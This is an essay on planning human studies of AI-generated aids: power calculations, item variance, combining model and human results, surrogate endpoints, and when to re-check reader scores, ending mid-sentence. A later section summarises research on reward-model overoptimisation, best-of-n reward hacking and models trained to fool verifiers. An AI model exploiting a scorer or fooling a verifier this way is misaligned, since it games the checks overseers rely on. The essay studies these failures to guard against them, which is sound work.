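If each person sees one kind of aid and answers ten items, a study needs about 560 people to reliably detect a selection effect of 5 percentage points, and about 14,000 to detect an effect of 1 point. Combining human results with a model reader's results can reduce these numbers, but so far only by about 10% to 15%. Model results can't safely replace people altogether.

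### The basic calculation

*Power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

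The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose students repair 60% of programs with unselected hints and 65% with selected ones. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,470.

If selected hints raise the rate to only 61%, n is about 37,500. The difference is a fifth as large, so the study needs about 25 times as many answers.

Because several answers from the same person aren't independent, researchers multiply n by

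1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 1,470 answers become about 2,800, or 280 people per group. Longer sessions don't help as much as one might hope. With 20 answers each, the study would still need about 213 people per group, so doubling everyone's work saves only a quarter of the recruits. (A within-subject design can save more, where carryover isn't a concern.)

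Gröner and Chiou (2026) paid people on Prolific $6 for a 30-minute task in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. The table uses that price for a half-hour session with ten short programs. For specialists, it uses an invented rate of $100 an hour. Neither column includes recruitment fees.

| Success rates compared | Independent answers per group | People per group | Cost with crowdworkers, both groups | Cost with specialists, both groups |
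|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 60% | 1,470 | 280 | $3,360 | $28,000 |
| 63% and 60% | 4,130 | 785 | $9,420 | $78,500 |
| 61% and 60% | 37,500 | 7,125 | $85,500 | $712,500 |

The budget should also allow for people who drop out or don't do the task. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people and analysed data from 30. If a hint study lost 30% of its recruits, it would need to recruit 800 people to end up with 560, and the cheapest study in the table would cost $4,800.

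Researchers should recruit enough people to detect the smallest benefit that would change a decision. If a developer wouldn't generate 64 candidates per hint to gain one point, they have no reason to spend $85,500 on a study to detect a one-point gain.

### Why more people can't make up for too few items

The calculation so far ignores differences between programs, which limit a study's precision however many people take part. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that when everyone responds to the same set of items, adding people typically raises power only towards a maximum below 100%. That maximum depends on the items and can be low.

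The variance of the estimated benefit has two parts:

variance from people and their answers + τ²/q,

where q is the number of programs and τ is the standard deviation of the true benefit across programs. Adding people shrinks only the first part. The table below keeps the earlier invented figure of 12 points for τ and assumes that the true average benefit is 5 points. It gives the power of a study with an unlimited number of people.

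| Programs | Smallest possible standard error (points) | Highest possible power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 | 22 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 38 |
| 32 | 2.1 | 65 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 92 |

Reaching 80% power would take at least 46 programs, even with infinitely many people. A realistic plan needs more programs, such as 90 with 560 people per group. Each person can still do just ten programs, as long as the researchers spread all 90 evenly across the participants.

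Using a single selected hint per program causes the same problem. In the example, τ² is 144. Suppose 80 of this comes from differences between programs and 64 from luck in which hint the system picked. If the researchers select four hints per program, each from a separate batch of candidates, and divide people among them, the 64 falls to 16. With 16 programs, the highest possible power then rises from 38% to 53%. Adding hints takes far less work than adding programs with good tests.

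*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) advises researchers who repeat a study to use new items as well as new people, and often more items than before. If a second hint study used the same 16 programs, any quirks of those programs would affect its results too.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) explain in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that significant results are more likely to be published, and that in a small study only a large observed effect is significant. Published effects from small studies therefore tend to be too big, even when the effect is real.

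Suppose selected hints help by 5 points, but each group has only 40 people. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the observed difference must be above 9.2 points to be significant. The study has about an 18% chance of finding a difference that large. When it does, the estimate averages about 12 points, more than twice the true benefit. A developer who believed that estimate would plan the next study with about 46 people per group, and that study would have only a 21% chance of detecting the real effect. Teams within a company will also overestimate benefits if they share only their significant results.

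Effect sizes from other people's studies can also mislead because psychologists often report *Cohen's d*, which is an effect divided by a standard deviation. It is meant to make studies comparable, but it depends on whether the standard deviation is for single answers or for people's averages. Brysbaert and Stevens analysed an experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words, each preceded by a briefly shown string of letters. People responded 16 milliseconds faster when the string was more similar to the word. That difference is a d of 0.09 for single responses and 0.87 for people's averages over all the words.

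The 5-point benefit of selected hints has a d of about 0.10 for single answers and 0.24 for averages of ten answers. Someone who took d from a study with many items per person and used it to plan a study with few items would recruit far too few people. For reaction-time experiments in which each person sees every condition, Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 responses per condition, such as 40 people each responding to 40 words. That rule doesn't apply to studies of hints, where each person sees only one kind of hint.

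### Google's text-simplification trial

Google ran one of the largest trials of AI-written aids so far. It used its Gemini models to rewrite difficult passages in plainer language, then tested the rewrites on almost 5,000 people (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*).

One Gemini model wrote the simplified texts, and the researchers used others to improve its prompt. In each round, the first model simplified 123 short texts. A second model rated each result's readability from 1 to 10. A third split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the rewrite and added up penalties for errors, such as 1 for a lost detail and 4 for a false addition. The prompt's score was the average readability rating minus a tenth of the average penalty. Another model then tried to write a better prompt. The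 researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off, and chose the final prompt by hand from the best ones.

This was heavy optimisation against model ratings rather than a reader score, because no model had to answer questions using the text.

The trial used 31 passages on six subjects, with two multiple-choice questions on each passage. The question writers did not see the simplified versions. Each participant read all the passages on one subject, and the researchers excluded people with a background in it. Within each subject, they randomly assigned people to six groups. The groups differed in whether they saw the original text, the simplified text or both, and in whether they could consult the text while answering. The paper gives the number of participants as 4,563, but its tables add up to 4,813, which also fits the 49,582 answers.

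The table compares people who had the simplified text with people who had the original, when both could consult it.

| Subject | People in all six groups | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research articles | 783 | 10 | +14.6 |
| Finance | 772 | 14 | +5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 817 | 8 | +3.8 |
| Law | 806 | 10 | +3.5 |
| Biology; literature and philosophy | 1,635 | 20 | about −2 |
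| All subjects | 4,813 | 62 | +3.9 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The −2 average for the two remaining subjects is an estimate worked out from the overall gain and the other figures, and it could easily be chance. Biomedical articles account for about 60% of the overall gain. When people couldn't look back at the text, accuracy was up to 9 points lower, but the simplified version still raised it by about 4 points.

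It is doubtful that the 3.5-point gain in law is significant, although Guidroz and colleagues describe it that way, along with the gains in finance and technical subjects. The interval for biomedical articles is 8.7 to 20.6, or about 6 points either way. The law passages had the same number of questions and about as many readers, and a similar margin around the law gain would include zero. People also became significantly more confident in their answers in biology and in literature, where their scores probably didn't improve.

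The researchers recruited more people rather than add passages, because choosing passages and writing questions took manual work. Their analysis compares people's average scores, so the interval of 1.6 to 6.3 points accounts for differences between people but not between passages. With the simplified text, accuracy rose by 38 points on one question and fell on others. If the true gain has a standard deviation of 10 points across passages (an invented figure), the interval would widen to about −0.3 to 8.1. The trial is good evidence that these 31 rewrites helped readers on average, but weaker evidence that the system would help with new passages.

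It also can't show whether the 824 rounds were worthwhile, since no group read texts written with the original prompt. If the rounds contributed 1 of the 3.9 points, a study would need about 9,000 people per group to detect that contribution with 80% power. This estimate is based on the precision of the comparison between original and simplified texts, which had about 800 people per group.

### Combining model and human results

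*Prediction-powered inference* uses many model results, which are easy to collect, to make an estimate from fewer human results more precise. The following example uses invented numbers to show how it could work in a hint study.

1. The researchers run the reader model on 2,100 programs with selected and unselected hints. For each program, they record how much more often the model succeeds with the selected hint.
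2. They pick 100 of the programs at random and test people on them with both kinds of hint. On average, people do 4 points better with the selected hints.
3. They compare the model's average gain on those 100 programs, which is 18 points, with its average gain on the other 2,000, which is 15. The random draw happened to include programs on which selected hints help the model more than usual.
4. If programs on which the model gains more are also those on which people gain more, the human estimate is probably a little high as well. The researchers therefore subtract a fraction of the 3-point difference. With a fraction of 0.2, the corrected estimate is 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 points.

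In the notation of Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the fraction is λ, and the general formula is

estimate = average human result − λ × (average model result on the items people did − average model result on the other items).

The formula uses only the difference between two model averages, not the model's 15-point gain as an estimate of how much people benefit. Over many random draws, that difference averages zero, so the result stays unbiased even if the model greatly overestimates the benefit.

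A poorly chosen λ, though, can make the estimate less precise than using no model data. Suppose that across programs the human gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the model's gains have a standard deviation of 30, and the correlation between them is 0.4. The best λ is then about 0.2, which lowers the standard error from 1.5 points without model data to about 1.4. If the researchers set λ to 1 and subtracted the whole difference, the standard error would rise to about 2.8. In practice, researchers estimate the best λ from the data.

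With that λ and plenty of model results,

variance with model results ≈ (1 − ρ²) × variance without them,

where ρ is the correlation between the model's results and people's. A correlation of 0.2 saves 4%, 0.4 saves 16% and 0.8 saves 64%. At 0.4, a study that needed 560 people would need about 470.

Even a good reader model may not reach a high ρ, because people's measured results contain noise. Suppose the true benefit has a standard deviation of 12 points across programs, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 9. The measured benefits then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15. If the model's gains correlate at 0.5 with the true benefits, they correlate at only 0.5 × 12/15 = 0.4 with the measured ones. Running the model more times can't remove the noise in the human data.

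The method also depends on people testing a random subset. If the researchers gave people only the programs on which the model gained most, the difference in step 3 would reflect that choice and not chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software for such analyses that draws the human-scored sample at random within each condition. In the paper's example, a researcher uses a model to grade 860 written responses and sensibly checks it against human scores for 30 responses per condition, but then leaves the model's errors out of the final analysis. Researchers also shouldn't use a model trained on the same human results.

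If a study covers several tasks, the model will probably predict human results better on some tasks than on others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) looks at how to divide a fixed number of human answers across questions before collecting any. A standard survey-sampling rule makes each task's share of the answers proportional to σ√(1 − ρ²), the spread in human results that the model can't predict. If two tasks have the same σ, but ρ is 0 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first should get 62.5% of the answers.

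### Why selection can weaken the correlation

Selection by reader score leaves hints with similar reader scores, and small differences in score say little about which hints help people more. Suppose the correlation between reader score and human success is 0.4 over all the candidates for a program (an invented figure). If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 candidates have scores with about 45% of the original standard deviation. The correlation among the hints kept is

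ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²),

where u is 0.45. This gives 0.19, so the saving falls from 16% to less than 4%.

The formula assumes that human success rises steadily with reader score. This assumption may fail under strong selection, because the top scores may come from leaked answers or from wording that helps only the model. The correlation could then be zero or negative. If every selected hint scores ten out of ten, the scores can't predict anything. Researchers should therefore estimate λ from the hints in the study rather than from a random set of candidates. Some correlation may remain because the benefit also varies between programs.

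### Can a model replace the people?

Hullman and colleagues call methods like prediction-powered inference *statistical calibration*. They contrast it with *heuristic substitution*, in which researchers show that a model's responses resemble people's in one setting and then use the model alone in similar settings. They consider substitution useful for exploring ideas but unsuitable for confirming an effect.

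In one comparison they review of 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulation that produces significant results this often is of little use for deciding whether selection works.

Even a highly accurate model biases a comparison if its errors differ between conditions. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. With selected aids, the errors are very likely to differ, because the aids are chosen for how well the model reader does with them. In the invented example with several levels of selection, going from a random hint to the best of 64 raised the reader's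 success rate by 35 points and the students' by one point.

Model data can validly replace human data only if the model's training data doesn't contain the kind of materials researchers want to draw conclusions about, and the model's errors don't change the estimate they are after. Researchers can sometimes check the training data, but checking the errors requires the human results that the model data was meant to replace. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, also concludes that simulated participants can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

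Calibration is safer, but its benefits have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions. In two social surveys, the improvement was at most 14%.

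Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to correct the model would be just as happy with the human data alone. With savings this small, they often would. An effective sample 13% larger would save about $380 on the crowdworker study that compares 65% with 60%, which hardly pays for the extra analysis. It would save about $3,200 on the specialist version.

### Using model estimates only if they pass a test

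Haobo Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, is more optimistic about substitution and proposes a gate. Researchers use the model's estimates only if these pass a series of checks:

1. Collect at least 500 pairs of human and model responses. Have at least 100 people check that the prompts clearly represent the intended conditions.
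2. Estimate the model's average error and how variable its responses are. Stop if the error, plus an allowance for unclear prompts, is as large as the effect of interest, or if the model's responses have more than ten times the variance of people's.
3. Generate enough model responses to make up for the error and the extra variance.
4. Run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the model's estimate of the effect is within a set margin of the human estimate. If it fails, discard the model's estimate.

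For step 3, the number of model responses per condition is

N_model = N_human × v ÷ (1 − B/Δ)²,

where N_human is the number of people a normal study would need per condition, v is the variance of the model's responses divided by that of people's, B is the error with its allowance, and Δ is the smallest effect of interest. In an example with 1,000 people per condition, v = 1.2, B = 0.007 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,623 model responses. Yang estimates that this would cut the cost of a two-condition survey by 75%, from $16,000 to about $4,006, using illustrative prices of $8 per person and 0.2 cents per model response.

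That estimate covers only the 500 people in step 1. The equivalence test also needs human data, and showing that two estimates are close can take more people than finding a difference. Another of Yang's examples has 100 people and 123 model responses per condition, with an equivalence margin of 0.02. With the variances given, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.039, so the test could not pass even if the estimates were identical. Yet Yang reports that it passed with p < 0.01. Even if the model matched people perfectly, the test would need about 1,700 people per condition to have an 80% chance of passing, no matter how many model responses the researchers generated.

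For hints, the equivalence test would also need a large sample: about 40,000 independent human answers per group, with success rates around 60% to 65% and a margin of one point. That is slightly more than researchers would need to detect a one-point effect directly. The gate can therefore save money only if researchers can justify using the model in many later studies after one successful test.

Step 2 can also miss an error in the selection effect, the error that matters most, because the formula uses the average over conditions. Suppose the reader overestimates people's success by 10 points with selected hints and underestimates it by 10 points with unselected ones. Its average error is zero, but it overestimates the selection effect by 20 points. Yang recommends plotting the error for each condition, which would reveal this, and a large enough equivalence test should also detect it. The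 proposal also excludes experiments unlike anything in the model's training data, and experiments with hints from a heavily optimised generator might well be among them.

### Using simulated people to plan a study

A model can also help researchers decide what to test on people, as SimEvals did for explanation methods. The human study can still reveal the model's wrong predictions, unless the researchers dropped the conditions that would have shown them.

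Gröner and Chiou tried this with a system that learns a user's writing style. The system summarises an article, the user edits the summary for a particular audience, and the system uses the edits to write a better summary of the next article. They compared three versions. One didn't learn from the edits, another was given the five latest pairs of original and edited summaries in its prompt, and the third kept a running list of the user's preferences.

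First, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play the user for 20 articles and four audiences. After a single edit, both learning versions beat the one that didn't learn, and then they stopped improving. The researchers therefore gave people only ten articles and two audiences, which halved the workload and the number of conditions.

The human results contradicted the simulation. The summaries did not need significantly less editing at the end than at the start when the five latest pairs were in the prompt. They did need significantly less with the running list, but the people in that group seemed to be just deleting sentences, perhaps because they were tired. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither learning version was worth the extra computation.

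They think GPT-4o was too easy to learn from. Its edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, and its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. A reader model could mislead in a similar way if it responds to improvements to a hint that are too small for a student to notice.

The human experiment is weak evidence that the learning versions don't work. Its groups had 8 to 13 people, so it could easily have missed a benefit. The researchers also excluded 16 people who hadn't changed the first summary, and exclusions were most common in the group with the running list. The researchers did keep all three versions in the human experiment, even though the simulation had suggested that two were better. Without the version that learned nothing, they would have had no baseline for judging the other two.

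Small effects are the hardest to screen with simulations. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. The choice between the best of 4 hints and the best of 16 may depend on an effect of one point, so a simulated result is a poor reason to drop either. Simulations are safer for finding confusing instructions, or for dropping items that the model always solves without a hint if a small pilot shows that people find them easy too.

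## When should a new human check be run?

A developer should normally run a new human check when the generator, reader model, task or audience changes, or when selection becomes stronger than it was when last tested on people. The developer should also run one after a set time, even if nothing seems to have changed. A human study can only show whether reader scores tracked human benefit under the conditions it tested.

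### The reader score as a surrogate endpoint

A reader score is a surrogate, because it stands in for how well people do with an aid. Medical researchers often use surrogates too, because a trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take many years. They measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, which they call a *surrogate endpoint*. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

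Prentice set a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, once researchers know a patient's surrogate results, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the true outcome. For hints, this means students should do equally well with two hints that have the same reader score, whichever system wrote them.

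In an invented example that fails this standard, a developer trains a generator on the reader score, which raises the share of high-scoring hints from 50% to 90%.

| | Original generator: students repair (%) | Trained generator: students repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints with a low reader score | 55 | 50 |
| Hints with a high reader score | 65 | 58 |
| All hints | 60 | 57 |

Students do better with high-scoring hints from either generator, and training produces more of those hints, yet students do about 3 points worse overall. This could happen if the trained generator adds a lot of detail to its hints that the reader model can use but students can't.

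Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For hints, they are:

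- people do at least as well with higher-scoring hints as with lower-scoring ones, whichever system wrote them;
- the new system's scores are at least as high as the old system's across the whole range;
- at any given score, people do at least as well with the new system's hints as with the old system's.

In the table, only the last condition fails. Best-of-n selection from an unchanged generator can't fail that way on any one program, because a selected hint is on average no different from a random candidate with the same score. But people may stop benefiting from higher scores near the top of the range, which random hints rarely reach. Training can cause both problems because it changes the hints.

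### Why a correlation across items isn't enough

A reader model and students will both repair easy programs and fail on hard ones, so their results would correlate across programs even if the hints made no difference to students. A developer needs to know whether batches of hints that help the reader model more also help students more.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, show that these two questions can have very different answers. Among patients with breast cancer who had drug treatment before surgery, those with no cancer left by the time of surgery later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on clearing the cancer explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (95% interval 0% to 25%). In trials of a drug treatment given after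 surgery, survival without relapse was a good surrogate for overall survival by both tests. The correlation among patients was 0.90, and the surrogate explained 85% of the variation between trials.

For aids, each "trial" compares two batches and measures both the model reader's gain and people's gain. Hullman and colleagues review similar evidence on language models that imitate survey participants. The correlation between simulated and human effects was about 0.85 across one collection of experiments and 0.5 across another, and the models overestimated the size of the effects in both.

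With enough past batches, a developer can estimate the risk that a new one will do harm. Suppose (all numbers invented) that past batches raised people's success by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the reader's by 15 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Let ρ be the correlation between the two gains across batches. If a new batch raises the reader's success by s points, the predicted human gain is

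4 + ρ × (3/10) × (s − 15),

with a standard deviation of 3√(1 − ρ²). This is a simplified version of the formula that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use, and it ignores noise in the reader's measured gain. To keep the risk of harm below 5%, the reader's gain must be at least 15 points if ρ is 0.6, and at least 29 points if ρ is 0.2. Medical statisticians call a minimum of this kind the *surrogate threshold effect*.

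Few developers will have enough batches for this. The interval in the breast cancer analysis was wide even with 12 large trials. The formula also assumes that the new batch resembles the old ones, which may not be true of a batch produced by much stronger selection.

### Why past validation expires

A surrogate can become less useful when conditions change. In advanced bowel cancer, researchers have used the time until the disease gets worse as a surrogate for survival. In 10 trials from a period when patients had few other drugs to try next, it explained 98% of the variation in the treatments' effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better follow-up treatments may weaken such a link. Something similar could happen with hints if students who get a bad one now ask a chatbot and repair the program anyway. Better hints would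 then make less difference to how many programs students repair.

Stronger selection is another reason. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an early experiment on this with GPT-3-era models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large model that scores texts played the part of the humans. They trained smaller models to predict its preferences, then selected texts that the smaller models scored highly. The large model's scores rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain followed the same form that Choi, Nam and Lee later used for human ratings:

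gain = α√d − βd,

where d is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence from random choice. The gain peaks at √d = α/(2β) and is back to zero when √d is twice that. The researchers chose this formula using results up to the best of 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to the best of 60,000.

Bell-curve noise in the scores can't explain the decline, because it makes the true gain smaller than the score suggests but doesn't stop that gain from rising. A decline means that either the noise doesn't follow a bell curve or the smaller model overrates certain kinds of text.

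Newer studies find similar patterns. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the true reward in best-of-n selection first rises and then collapses as n grows. Its method for finding the best stopping point needs a sample of true rewards, which for aids means human results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in robot-control models, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores as n grew. Picking candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped modestly.

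More training data makes a learned score safer, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the researchers trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a larger model in place of people. Their theory implies that the safe amount of divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it requires roughly squaring that number. The predicted growth in the peak gain fit their experiments well. This is relevant to scores learned from human data, such as the human decision simulator of Shu and colleagues, but it doesn't give a limit for an off-the-shelf reader model. A developer has to find that limit by testing people.

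A bigger reader may also be harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained models to fool their verifiers with wrong maths solutions. After the initial round of verifier training, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's computing power. Against a verifier with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. But a bigger reader may also know more than the audience, so an upgrade that makes the reader harder to exploit can also make it less representative of the people it stands in for.

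None of these optimisation experiments measured how well people performed with an aid. They are good evidence that a score can stop working as optimisation gets stronger, but they can't show at what n that will happen for students.

### How far is a system from the tested range?

The divergence formula for best-of-n selection, ln n − (n − 1)/n, roughly measures how far a system has moved beyond the range tested on people.

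| Candidates (n) | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |

If a human study tested the best of 16 and the system now uses the best of 64, the divergence has risen from 1.84 to 3.17, well outside the tested range. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls the formula an upper bound. Ties between candidates make the true figure lower.

The formula can't be used to compare best-of-n selection with training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain. A developer who switches from the best of 16 to a trained generator therefore needs a new human study, even if the new system's divergence is 1.5, which is within the range tested for best-of-n selection.

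### Can other reader models replace the check?

Comparing a reader model's scores with those of other models may not replace a human check. Roytburg and colleagues found that reader models can agree closely with each other. They used 84,396 reasoning traces to rank 12 models by how much each model's partial traces helped weaker models. The rankings based on two small readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, had an average correlation of 0.90. Rankings based on OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat stronger reader, correlated with these at 0.80 to 0.96.

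This is useful evidence that the rankings don't depend on one reader's quirks. The study also gives a good reason to run a check after upgrading a generator. Of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems, but its traces ranked eleventh for helping weaker models.

Agreement among models can't establish that people benefit, because the models may share blind spots. They learned from similar data and process every word they are given. In this study, longer traces tended to help the weak models more (a correlation of 0.68), but a person might give up halfway through one. Mathematically, two model readers' scores can correlate at 0.9 with each other while neither correlates with human benefit. Roytburg and colleagues note that human readers may differ from models.

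Disagreement between reader models is more informative than agreement. Suppose (with invented numbers) that in January, selected hints beat random ones by 15 points for the reader model that chose them and by 11 points for a *held-out reader*, a model that plays no part in selection. By June the gaps are 24 and 10 points. The extra selection is helping only the model that does the selecting, so the hints should be tested on people again. The held-out reader should come from a different developer if possible, so that the two models share fewer quirks.

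### What should trigger a check?

The triggers below are proposals, not an established protocol for AI-written aids. Medicine has related rules. Under the CONSORT-Surrogate guideline, researchers should report whether their surrogate has been validated for the treatment, disease and population in their trial, but the guideline doesn't specify when to validate it again. The US Food and Drug Administration goes further with the breast cancer surrogate, the clearing of cancer before surgery. It accepts this surrogate as grounds for accelerated approval, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

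| Trigger | Reason | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained generator | Hints with the same score may help people less | Experiments with people |
| New reader model | It may know more than the audience | Experiments with people |
| New task or subject | A score can work for one task and fail for another | Medical trials |
| New audience | Beginners and experts need different help | Experiments with people |
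| Selection beyond the tested level | Human gains may have peaked | Experiments with models |
| Reader scores rise but a held-out reader's don't | Selection may be exploiting one model's quirks | Statistical reasoning alone |
| Length or style drifts | People may not read the new hints in the same way | Statistical reasoning alone |
| More complaints or known errors | Something may have gone wrong that the score misses | Statistical reasoning alone |
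| Time limit reached | Users and their other tools change | Medical trials; the interval is a judgement |

The evidence supports the reason given for running a new check, but no experiment has established where to set the thresholds. For example, a developer could record the average length of the aids in the last human study and run a new check if that average changes by more than 20%. Complaints are a useful warning, but a lack of complaints is no more reassuring than good ratings.

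### A worked spot check

Suppose a programming course shows students the best of 16 hints (all numbers in this example are invented). In the original study, students repaired 66% of programs with selected hints and 60% with unselected ones, a selection effect of 6 percentage points. Six months later, the developer runs a spot check.

1. **Sample the hints.** The developer picks 90 programs at random from those for which students recently requested hints. The selected-aid group gets the hints that the system actually showed. For the unselected-aid group, each hint is a fresh random draw from all 16 candidates, so the system has to store the ones it rejected. Programs that drew complaints go into a separate analysis, because including them on purpose would make the sample unrepresentative.
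2. **Recruit people.** The developer recruits 180 new people with first-year programming skills and randomly assigns half to each group. Each person repairs ten programs. At $6 each, this costs $1,080.
3. **Apply a rule fixed in advance.** The system fails if the estimated selection effect is below zero.
4. **Act on the result.** If the system fails, the course immediately starts showing random candidates instead of selected ones. The developer then looks for the cause and tests weaker selection, such as the best of 4.

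The developer has decided that the check must reliably catch a drop of 10 points, from +6 to −4. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which gives these chances of failing the check.

| True selection effect now (points) | Chance that the system fails the check (%) |
|---|---|
| +6 (no change) | 4 |
| +3 | 19 |
| 0 | 50 |
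| −4 | 88 |

So the check misses a drop to −4 about 12% of the time and a drop to zero half the time. To catch a drop to zero 88% of the time with the same 4% false alarm rate, the check would need about 500 people and 250 programs, and the pass mark would have to rise to 2.4 points.

Passing the check rules out only a large failure. If the estimate is +2, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +9, which is far too wide to show that selection still helps.

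The check needs a group that gets unselected aids. If people repair 58% of programs with selected hints, down from 66%, selection may have stopped working, or the new programs may be harder. If people with unselected hints repair 52%, the selection effect is still 6 points.

### Looking at the results more than once

A researcher may want to look at the results as they come in and stop early if they are bad. Each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm, which is a significant result when there is no real effect. With a 5% test at each of five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

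A *group-sequential test* prevents this by fixing the number of looks in advance and making each test stricter. With five looks, requiring p below 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Alternatively, the test can require very strong evidence at the early looks and p below about 0.041 at the last. The study then rarely stops early, but it loses very little power if it runs to the end.

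An *always-valid test* lets researchers look as often as they like, without planning the looks. One version pairs each person in the selected-aid group with someone in the unselected-aid group and keeps a running measure of evidence, E. After k pairs,

E = e^(k(1 − D)/90),

where D is the average difference in success so far, in percentage points. E compares how well the results fit a selection effect of −4 with how well they fit one of +6. The 90 comes from assuming that the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 30 points. If the true effect is still +6 or more, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks.

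If the differences average −4, E reaches 20 after 54 pairs, so the developer can stop with 108 people instead of 180. If they average +6, E is about 0.05 after those 54 pairs. With the same maximum number of people, this test will catch a real failure slightly less often than a single analysis at the end. The test also assumes the pairs are independent, so each pair should get newly drawn programs from a large pool.

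The running total should restart after every trigger. Otherwise, months of good results will have pushed E so low that a new failure takes a long time to show up.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If nothing is wrong, 12 monthly checks with a false-alarm rate of 3.8% have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. One option is to switch off selection after a failed check and immediately repeat the check with new people. A working system would fail both checks about 0.14% of the time, and a system with an effect of −4 would fail both about 77% of the time. Because a harmful system can sometimes pass the repeat, a pass should lead to a larger study if the harm could be serious.

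### How often is a check worth its cost?

The best interval depends on what a check costs and how much harm a missed failure does. Let C be the cost of a check, T the number of months between checks, λ the monthly chance that selection starts doing harm, L the monthly loss while it does, and m the chance that a check misses it. If failures are rare, the average monthly cost is about

C/T + λLT × (½ + m/(1 − m)).

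A failure begins on average halfway between two checks, which explains the ½. The other term in the brackets adds the extra waiting time when a check misses the failure. The cost is lowest when

T = √(C ÷ [λL × (½ + m/(1 − m))]).

Suppose the course provides 20,000 hints a month. If students repair 4 percentage points fewer programs with selected hints than with random ones, they repair 800 fewer programs a month. If each repair is worth $1 and λ is 5%, a $1,080 check that misses 12% of failures is worth running about every six and a half months.

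The least certain number here is λ, which a developer can only guess before running several checks. The best interval is about 15 months if λ is 1% a month, and about three months if it is 20%. A time limit of six months is therefore a reasonable but somewhat arbitrary starting point for this course.

The same reasoning shows when a trigger justifies an immediate check. If a new generator has a 30% chance of making selection harmful and the next scheduled check is six months away, checking now saves about

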